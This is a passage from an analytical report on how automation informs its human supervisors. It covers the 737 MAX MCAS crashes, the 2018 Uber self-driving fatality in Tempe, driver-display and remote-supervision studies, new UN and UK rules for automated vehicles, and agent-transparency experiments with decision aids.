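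The crew of flight 610 faced the same stick shaker and conflicting displays the next morning. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. After two automatic nose-down movements, the pilots extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, so the movements stopped, but the pilots had no way of knowing why. They retracted the flaps again, and over the next six minutes MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The pilots reversed each movement except the last few, which they reversed only partly, and they never used the cutout switches.

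The two minutes with the flaps extended are the best evidence that disclosure could have saved flight 610. A crew that knew MCAS activated only with the flaps up could have kept them extended and returned to Jakarta, even without working out which sensor had failed.

The Ethiopian crew faced a larger sensor error. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reproduces the Ethiopian investigators' summary of the flight in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, together with its own objections to their report. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started. He engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it disconnected after 33 seconds.

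When the flaps were up, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, where a lower number means more nose-down trim. The captain pulled back with more than 90 pounds (about 40 kilograms) of force but used his electric trim for only about two seconds. Five seconds later, MCAS started again. This time he trimmed for nine seconds, which cancelled the second movement but not the first. The crew had meanwhile discussed and set the cutout switches, so the stabiliser did not move when MCAS issued a third command.

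The crew had stopped MCAS about half a minute after it first activated, but the stabiliser was stuck at 2.3 units. The captain had to keep pulling hard to hold the aircraft level. The engines were still at take-off thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating, and the air pressing on the stabiliser made the hand wheel extremely hard to turn. About two and a half minutes later, the recorder registered two brief inputs from the electric trim switches, from which the NTSB infers that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds afterwards, MCAS activated for the last time and moved the stabiliser to 1 unit. The aircraft dived into the ground, reaching 500 knots.

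| | Previous Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the failure sent to airlines beforehand | No | No | Yes, four months earlier |
| Difference between the sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Automatic nose-down commands | Several | More than 20 | 4, one without effect |
| Cutout switches | Used, and left in cutout | Not used | Used, then apparently reversed |
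| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed | Crashed |

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing classified an MCAS malfunction as "major" because it expected pilots to deal with one quickly. The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used when it assessed the hazard, all of them consistent with FAA guidance. The crews' actual experience was rather different:

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
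|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls | The crew of the previous Lion Air flight noticed only after several activations |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian captain pulled with up to 125 pounds of force |
| Pilots immediately trim away heavy control forces | After the first activation, the Ethiopian captain trimmed for about two seconds |
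| Pilots follow the memorised procedure | One of the three crews never set the cutout switches, and another apparently reversed them |

Boeing had tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Because the tests did not include a failed sensor, the pilots had no stick shaker and no warnings that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. Boeing had therefore tested whether pilots could recognise a runaway stabiliser when almost nothing else was wrong. Even so, a Boeing document that congressional investigators later made public recorded a typical response time of about four seconds, and found that a delay of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic. That leaves little time for a crew that first has to work out which of several alarms matters.

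The alarms also called for different responses. Pilots respond to a stick shaker by lowering the nose to recover from a stall, while an airspeed alert and a runaway stabiliser each have their own checklist. The stick shaker warned of a stall that was not happening. The other indications gave correct information about some part of the system, but no indication identified the failed sensor or showed the crew what to do first.

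The NTSB compared this with Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed probes. The crew received a series of failure messages that did not help them diagnose the blockage or find the right procedure. The board cites research suggesting that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response. Adding messages to make a system more transparent can therefore make it harder to control.

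The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other airliner makers to reassess any failure for which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering every alert that might accompany the failure. It asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions and to make those methods part of certification. It also wanted the FAA to set standards for diagnostic tools that would direct pilots to the most urgent action, and then to require their installation. The board believed that designers should limit the consequences of human error, whoever makes it. When it published the recommendations, its chairman stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions.

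### Why the bulletin did not save flight 302

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add to the MAX's flight manual a description of how a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and growing control forces. Pilots were to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, set the switches to cutout and leave them there. A note added that they could first use the electric trim to relieve the forces on the column. The order did not name MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines in a separate message a few days later.

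Ethiopian Airlines passed the information to its pilots through Logipad, an electronic document system. The BEA objects that the airline used no other method and so could not tell whether crews had read or understood the instructions. This leaves some doubt about how well informed the crew of flight 302 were. They discussed the cutout switches and used them after only two activations of the function, whereas the crew of flight 610 countered more than 20 without doing so. Ordinary training on a runaway stabiliser could explain the difference, but it seems more likely that the bulletin helped the crew of flight 302 identify the problem and stop the function.

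The bulletin did not help the Ethiopian crew recover the aircraft. They set the cutout switches before they had trimmed out the first MCAS movement, and only the bulletin's note mentioned that they could trim before using the switches. The bulletin also gave them no reason to expect that the same sensor fault would affect the thrust. According to the BEA, the fault prevented the autothrottle from making its usual change of mode, which left the engines at take-off power. The Lion Air crew on the flight before the crash had been able to trim by hand once the motor was off. The Ethiopian crew were flying much faster, which made trimming by hand physically very difficult.

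The Ethiopian and foreign investigators disagree about how far the crew were responsible. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau identified repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the bureau's view that the crew could not have recovered without an applicable procedure or appropriate training. In its final report, quoted in Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*, the bureau argued that a sufficiently unusual situation "can lead to a total loss of understanding", and called the stick shaker a major disruption. Its lead investigator blamed Boeing for failing to disclose the problems with MCAS "early and attentively", according to Africanews (2022).

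The BEA agrees that MCAS contributed to the crash, but thinks the Ethiopian report neglects what the crew did, especially before MCAS first activated. The pilots did not complete the stall procedure or run the unreliable airspeed checklist, both of which include disconnecting the autothrottle. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, although the stall procedure requires disengaging it, and nobody reduced thrust when the aircraft flew too fast. The first officer, who had about 300 flight hours, seems to have been overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. The NTSB also asked for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. The Ethiopian bureau did not include either agency's comments in the text of its report, and the BEA complains that the link the bureau provided led to the wrong version.

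Each side had some reason to favour its own account. The Ethiopian state owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country where Boeing builds the aircraft. The BEA had no obvious motive to protect Boeing, because its home country has a large share in Airbus, Boeing's main rival. Its account of the missed steps is specific and plausible. The BEA also notes that crews who flew the scenario in a simulator instinctively used as much electric trim as they needed, though they presumably expected trouble. The claim that no recovery was possible looks too strong, because the forces would have been much lighter if the crew had trimmed more before the cutout or reduced thrust.

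But if the NTSB is right about competing alerts, the cockpit itself made the crew likely to miss the steps the BEA lists. The airspeed and altitude messages appeared on both pilots' displays within about seven seconds of the stick shaker starting, and the BEA itself concludes that the crew most probably never saw them.

The previous Lion Air flight is a counterexample to the claim that pilots must understand a system to control it. Its crew had never heard of MCAS, but they could see the trim moving and had a switch that stopped it. Flight 302 suggests that being told about a failure is not enough. Three flights with such different sensor errors and speeds are too few to show how much difference knowledge made on average. But not knowing seems likely to have mattered on flight 610, whose crew had several minutes in which they could have used a simple fact about the flaps.

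### Informing the pilot and limiting the system

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to return to service in November 2020. Some of the changes to the aircraft gave pilots more information, while others restricted what MCAS could do. Boeing announced the main software limits in its response to the Indonesian report. In 2026 it introduced further changes on the largest model, the 737-10, and described them in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026).

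| Change | Effect | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS in the manuals, revised checklists and simulator training | Informs the pilot | Return to service |
| "Angle of attack disagree" alert on every aircraft | Informs the pilot | Return to service |
| MCAS activates only if both sensors agree | Limits the system | Return to service |
| MCAS activates only once in response to a false reading | Limits the system | Return to service |
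| Pilots can always overcome MCAS with the control column | Limits the system | Return to service |
| Software checks block or replace faulty sensor data | Limits the system | 737-10 |
| "AOA FAIL" message naming the left or right sensor | Informs the pilot | 737-10 |
| Switch that turns off a false stick shaker | Removes a distraction | 737-10 |

The limits on MCAS would have been the most help to the two crews that crashed. The sensor readings differed by about 20 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other, so the redesigned function would not have activated on either. The disagree alert alone would have given the crews one more message to notice, and the Ethiopian crew had apparently missed two. Training would probably have helped more than the alert, since it could have taught pilots to trim before using the cutout switches and let them practise this with the stick shaker running.

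Even with MCAS restricted, a failed sensor could still set off the stick shaker and distort the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. The 737-10 adds five software monitors that check whether each sensor behaves as it should at particular points in a flight. For example, a sensor's reading should rise briefly as the aircraft lifts off and settle near zero once it gains speed. If a bird hits the sensor, the reading may jump and the current to its heater may stop. When a check fails, the software withholds the faulty data from other systems or substitutes a default value. The pilots see a single message that identifies the sensor, so they no longer have to work through a long checklist to find it.

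Boeing says that its engineers searched several million 737 flight records and that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's own test on past failures, and a new kind of failure might not trigger any of the five checks. The stick-shaker switch is a backup for that case. Canada's regulator insisted on it because the alert's noise and vibration made it harder for pilots to fly safely, and being able to turn the alert off gives them more control.

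### Crew-alerting rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, after the crashes, Congress required by law that new airliners have a crew-alerting system that helps pilots rank failures and respond to them, much as the NTSB had asked. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were then still awaiting approval. In December 2022, Congress waived the deadline that would have applied the standard to them, as Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* explains. In exchange, it required the sensor improvements and the means of silencing false alerts across the whole MAX family. Under the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2025), a notice to airlines, Boeing must pay for these changes.

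The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) ties the deadlines for the safety improvements to approval of the MAX 10. The FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight-control software and crew alerts. It approved the MAX 10 on 20 October, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). From October 2027, every newly built MAX must have the improvements to receive an airworthiness certificate. Airlines have until October 2029 to retrofit aircraft already in service. Until then, pilots may still fly a MAX on which a single failed sensor can set off a stick shaker that has no off switch.

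## The 2018 Tempe crash and what supervisors of self-driving cars are shown

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the safety driver heard no alarm until a fifth of a second before it. Pilots of the 737 MAX, by contrast, had too many alarms to sort through.

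According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was that the driver failed to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The board also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers. The car recorded enough data to compare what its software had computed at each moment with what the driver was doing and hearing.

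### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software was meant to handle anything it met on the road:

1. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect an object.
2. The software classifies it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
3. It assigns the object a likely goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, should continue along that lane.
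4. It predicts a path from this goal and from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history.
5. If that path crosses the car's own, the software changes the car's speed or route.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her tracking history, and it could not detect from a single position that she was moving across the road. Its prediction of her path then depended on the new label. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so when she had that label it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle and kept the label for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in.

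| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Not yet detected | None | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Looking down, no alert |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Looking down, no alert |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down, no alert |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down, no alert |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | Looking down, no alert |
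| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down, no alert |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down, no alert |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Looking down, no alert |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later, no alert |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Hears an alert, then takes the wheel |

Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted that the pedestrian would cross, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

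At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which included any case that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The driver was expected to take over during that second if the danger was real, but the system gave her no signal that it had begun.

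Uber's design allowed hard braking only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the 39-mile-per-hour impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The tablet beside her displayed the route and the car's movement, and nothing on it had required her input for the previous 19 minutes.

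### How much time a warning would have given

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB estimates that Herzberg would have entered the driver's normal field of view 3.9 seconds before the impact, as the car left a curve. Full braking, at 0.92 g on that road, would have stopped the car in about 2.1 seconds. The board therefore estimates that an attentive driver would have had about 1.9 seconds after leaving the curve to start braking.

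This figure is cautious, because a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 19.7 metres per second (44 miles per hour) and 9.0 metres per second squared, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds at full speed. If the brakes took hold at once, the driver could have started braking as late as 1.1 seconds before the impact and still stopped short of the point of impact.

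| Possible cue | Seconds before impact | Seconds left to react, by the NTSB's method | Seconds left to react, by stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors first detect Herzberg | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Herzberg comes into an attentive driver's view | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Volvo's own collision warning, if switched on | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Software registers an emergency | 1.2 | None | 0.1 |
| Alert sounds | 0.2 | None | None |

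Drivers commonly need a second or more to react to something unexpected, so an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would at most have reduced the speed of the collision. A useful warning had to come earlier, when the software was not predicting a collision and could have shown the driver only an object near the car's path with a label that kept changing. An alert triggered by the changing label might have made her look up in time. But if labels often changed when there was no danger, drivers would soon learn to ignore such alerts.

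The collision warning in the table belonged to Volvo's factory-installed safety system, which also brakes automatically. Uber's system switched off this safety system during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

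After the crash, Uber made changes that did not require the driver to know anything more. It kept Volvo's system on, removed the one-second delay, and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Both companies had an interest in these results, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

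### What Uber could have seen

The driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Her training had covered the system's limitations and pedestrians who cross unexpectedly, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. But she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. An account in her name was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its records contain no interaction at that time.

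The board calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. This is plausible, since months of mostly uneventful driving could have led her to believe that the car did not need supervision. However, the show was already playing when she set off, so the crash isn't a clear example of the fading attention that Bainbridge described in motivated people.

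Uber could have discovered the driver's phone use from the camera in the car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with a single driver, so there was no second person to keep watch or possibly object to the phone. As with the Patriot test results, the most useful information existed before the accident but did not reach anyone who acted on it.

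Uber later went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports it to a supervisor. If such a system had been set to chime after three seconds, it would have sounded three seconds before the impact and left the Tempe driver between about 0.9 and 1.9 seconds to react, which might have been just enough. Earlier chimes would probably have done more good, because she looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the last three minutes, and for 26.5 seconds at a stretch on her previous lap.

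### Telling drivers how and why

Experiments on what a car should tell its driver mostly involve people who are paying attention. In an early example, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The car braked automatically for obstacles. About a second before it braked, a voice said "Car is braking" (the "how" message), "Obstacle ahead" (the "why" message), both, or nothing.

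Koo and colleagues compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. Only the number of times drivers strayed over the edge of the road differed significantly. Drivers who heard only the "how" message strayed 2.81 times on average, against 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. Without the "how" message, adding the "why" made no difference. The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" on its own encourages drivers to leave responsibility to the car. Drivers liked the combined message least, even though those who heard it drove most safely.

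The study is thin evidence that explanations improve safety. Its one positive result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance after a standard correction for testing six measures. The study also describes no failures of the automatic braking, so it did not test whether the messages help a driver catch a mistake. It does give some reason not to announce an action without stating its cause.

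### Failures without a warning

A failure is silent when the system misses a hazard and does not ask the driver to take over. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether displays help in such cases. They divided 48 drivers who owned cars with driver assistance or knew how it worked into four groups. One group saw a simulated view of the road with nothing added. The others saw the same view with projected coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a projected green line marking the car's planned path, or both. Half the drivers drove by day and half by night.

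Each driver met six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, it was hidden at first, such as behind a parked car. During a failure, the display showed no box around the hazard, or showed the planned path running straight through it. The displays accurately reflected the software's mistaken picture of the scene, so drivers had to notice the missing box or the faulty path.

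Drivers took over in about 85 per cent of the failures, on average 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. The summary of results covers only 218 of the 288 failures that the 48 drivers were meant to face. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Light and visibility mattered much more, with drivers succeeding more often by day and when the hazard was in plain view.

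| Display, compared with no display | Self-rated situation awareness (average 5.2) | Trust (average 46) | Successful takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | 0.6 higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 16 higher | No significant difference |
| Both | No significant difference | 21 higher | No significant difference |

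The researchers nevertheless argue that the displays helped indirectly. In a separate analysis, all three displays were associated with higher situation awareness, and drivers who rated their awareness higher were more likely to take over. But drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, so those who had just avoided a crash may have rated their awareness higher because of it. The paper is also inconsistent about night driving, when drivers felt less aware according to the results but more aware according to the discussion. However, the experiment does not show that the displays were useless, because it had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

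More worryingly, the two displays that included the planned path raised drivers' trust in a system that failed six times in a single drive, without measurably improving their response. A manufacturer that chose between displays by asking drivers which car they trusted more could easily pick the wrong display.

In Tempe, boxes on the windscreen would have shown a label switching between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. The driver would have had to look up to see it, and then she could have seen Herzberg too. The simulator participants had also practised on a silent failure, so they had more reason to expect one than the Tempe driver had on her 74th lap of a familiar route.

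### Supervising from a distance

A driver in the car can check a display against the road, but a remote supervisor sees the road only through the vehicle's cameras, so she depends much more on what the system sends her. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested whether touch could help. Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They used four camera views, a vest that vibrated to show each hazard's direction with the screens off, or both together. Everyone tried all three arrangements with both the car and the drone, and rated their own situation awareness.

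| Vehicle | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

When the results for the car and the drone were combined, both arrangements with the vest scored significantly higher than the screens alone, and neither significantly changed the participants' workload. The drone was harder to supervise throughout, partly because hazards could come from above and below.

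Oddly, people with no picture felt better informed than people with four camera views. The participants also reported how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order, but the published results contain only the ratings. The vest may have made its wearers more aware, or only more confident, since a buzz on the left shoulder is easier to interpret than four moving pictures. No one had to intervene or answer by a deadline, although a vehicle approaching from 50 metres at 15 metres per second arrives in just over three seconds.

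The vest also vibrated for every hazard. A vest connected to Uber's software and set to signal predicted collisions would have stayed still until about a second before the impact. A remote supervisor who had learned to rely on it might take its stillness to mean all was well. Experiments on remote supervision would be more informative if the signal sometimes failed, as it did in the study of silent failures.

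### What the rules ask of drivers and manufacturers

Regulators can try to keep the driver attentive or stop depending on her. The United Nations (UN) regulation on driver control assistance systems tries to keep her attentive. It covers cars that steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible, and it was due to take effect in September 2024, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. Robotics and Automation News (2025) describes requirements for "hands-off" systems, which let the driver release the wheel but require her to keep watching the road. Manufacturers must prove compliance in tests that focus particularly on driver monitoring. The car must warn an inattentive driver with increasing urgency and stop if she still does not respond.

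These requirements address the Tempe driver's inattention. They help an attentive driver much less when the system fails without warning, because the driver still has to spot the hazard without help.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum took the second approach for fully automated driving when it adopted the first global rules, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One instrument is for countries that approve new models before sale, and the other is for countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, said in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that implementation would probably start in late 2026 or early 2027. The framework leaves out driver-assistance systems, as CTV News' *First global rules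 adopted for self-driving cars* notes, so they remain under the earlier regulation.

An automated driving system under these rules performs the whole driving task while it is active, so nobody in the car has to catch its mistakes from moment to moment. The manufacturer must instead present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must also have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting on its vehicles after sale. The rules also set requirements for data recording and for fallback, meaning what happens when the system cannot continue.

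Under this approach, the system must be transparent to regulators, who have months to study the evidence, rather than to the driver. Uber would have had to explain in a safety case what its software did about people crossing away from crosswalks, and why a second without braking was acceptable. A reviewer could have objected before the car went on the road. But a safety case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. Boeing assessed the hazards of MCAS using assumptions about pilots that it had not tested realistically.

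The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the same distinction in law. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a system that needed a supervisor like the one in Tempe could not qualify as self-driving. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way likely to mislead people into thinking the car drives itself.

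Some authorised cars will still have a "user-in-charge", a person who may have to take over. While the car drives itself, she is not liable for how it drives. The car can require her to take over only through a "transition demand", which she must be able to perceive and which must give her enough time to prepare. The law still relies on informing a person, but she is not the last safeguard, because the car must deal with the situation safely if she does not respond. A licensed operator will be responsible for overseeing cars with no such person on board. The Act also provides for companies to share safety data and for inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government has aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

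Prototypes with a safety driver largely fall outside these approval schemes and are subject to national or local testing rules. Under the order in force when Herzberg died, Arizona required a written statement of compliance only from companies that tested with nobody in the car, so Uber did not have to submit one. Companies could also submit safety self-assessments to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, but these were voluntary at the time, and NHTSA did not approve or reject them. The NTSB later recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing self-driving systems on public roads. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation in a letter to the board.

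## Experiments with recommended plans for uncrewed vehicles

Experimenters can give people the same kind of decision many times, with and without an explanation, which is impossible with a real accident such as the Tempe crash. Psychologists have done this most thoroughly with a military planning task in which a computer recommends one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The recommendation is sometimes wrong, and participants either accept it or pick the other vehicle. The experimenters vary how much of the computer's reasoning participants can see.

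If operators need to see a system's reasons to correct it, those who see more of the reasoning should catch more wrong recommendations. They did in one early American experiment, but mostly did not in a longer series of Australian experiments, where they did accept more correct recommendations.

### The three-level model

Most of these experiments draw on a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. The model sets out what a display should show about the machine to support each of the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting).

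| Level | What the display shows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goals and proposed action | Send the drone to the search area |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | The drone is faster, and speed matters most today |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | Arrival in 12 minutes, though fog may slow it |

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only two of the three, the proposed action and the expected outcome. They expected extra information to add to the operator's workload unless designers presented it well. They also expected that transparency would not always raise trust, and would lower it when it showed that a machine was unreliable. In their view, a good display leads people to accept the machine's advice more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

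### Early experiments in the United States

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants defend a base using vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. A software agent proposed two plans and recommended Plan A. Bhaskara (2017) gives the results in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency:

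| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The reasons reliably improved both figures. The uncertainty information, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, reliably improved only the rejection of wrong recommendations. Neither addition slowed people down or increased their workload. Participants with the fullest display accepted fewer than half as many wrong plans as those with the most basic one, which is the best evidence in the field that operators need transparency to correct a machine.

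The experiment's design favoured transparency in one respect, however. The information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a participant who read it carefully could see that a wrong plan did not fit the facts. When a real system errs because its information about the situation is incorrect, its explanation is likely to contain the same error, as would have happened if Uber's software had displayed its changing labels for Elaine Herzberg.

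*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar base-defence task and also found that transparency made people more accurate. Bhaskara summarises early results from this line of work, in which participants accepted correct recommendations most often when they saw reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty together, but rated that display the least usable. The early report gave no significance tests for either result.

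Adding information did not always help. Bhaskara describes an experiment in which an agent recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but the improvement disappeared when it also gave the age of the fog report. In another experiment, people monitoring a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers understood its situation better when they saw the outcomes it predicted, but not when the display also showed uncertainty. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had tested a similar robot display on 45 students and found no reliable difference in situation awareness or workload between three levels of transparency.

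### The Western Australian task

Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia developed their own version of the task, in consultation with Australia's defence scientists. A mission runs as follows:

1. A map shows two vehicles. Each has a figure for travel time, for fuel use and for how easily others could discover it, and lower figures are better.
2. Percentages show how much each of the three matters on this mission. A split of 80, 10 and 10 is easy to handle, while 40, 40 and 20 is harder.
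3. Symbols mark conditions such as rain. A condition on a vehicle's path changes one of its figures, and the participant can ignore the rest.
4. A decision aid called the Recommender names one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B.
5. The participant chooses a plan, usually within about half a minute, and then learns whether she and the Recommender were right.

The low-transparency display shows only how heavily the Recommender weighted each figure. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each figure, with bar charts of its calculations. Labels above each bar show the conditions the Recommender took into account and the amount it added or subtracted for them.

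The Recommender makes mistakes by overlooking a condition or miscalculating its effect. For example, it may add only 10 minutes to a journey for a storm that adds 14. The high display then shows the wrong number, which the participant can catch by comparing the chart with the map. A few correct recommendations also contain a harmless mistake, so that participants cannot reject the advice whenever they spot an error.

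Participants with the low-transparency display can still work out the right answer from the map. The experiments therefore test whether transparency helps people who can check the advice themselves but have little time to do so.

### Telling accuracy from agreement

A display that persuaded people to accept everything would ensure that they accepted all the right advice, but they would catch no mistakes. Researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish right advice from wrong from how inclined they are to agree. They start with two rates:

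- The hit rate, H, is the share of right recommendations that people accept.
- The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject. The remaining share, F, is the rate at which they accept wrong advice.

From these they calculate sensitivity, d′, and bias, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling right advice from wrong. Bias is negative for someone who leans towards agreeing.

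Suppose one person accepts 84 per cent of right advice and 16 per cent of wrong advice, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a bias of 0. A second person accepts 93 per cent of right advice and 31 per cent of wrong advice. The second person's sensitivity is also about 2, but the bias is −0.5, which means that this person is more inclined to accept advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

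### The two experiments of 2025

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, used a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. They told participants it was highly reliable but not perfect. In Experiment 1, 73 students each completed 150 missions. They used the low-transparency display for 50 missions and the high-transparency display for another 50, in mixed order. For the remaining 50, they chose a display each time. Before every mission, they had six seconds to study the map without the advice.

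| Experiment 1 | Low | High | Self-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | .88 | .92 | .91 |
| Bias, c | −.30 | −.48 | −.42 |
| Wrong advice accepted, F (calculated) | .28 | .33 | .31 |

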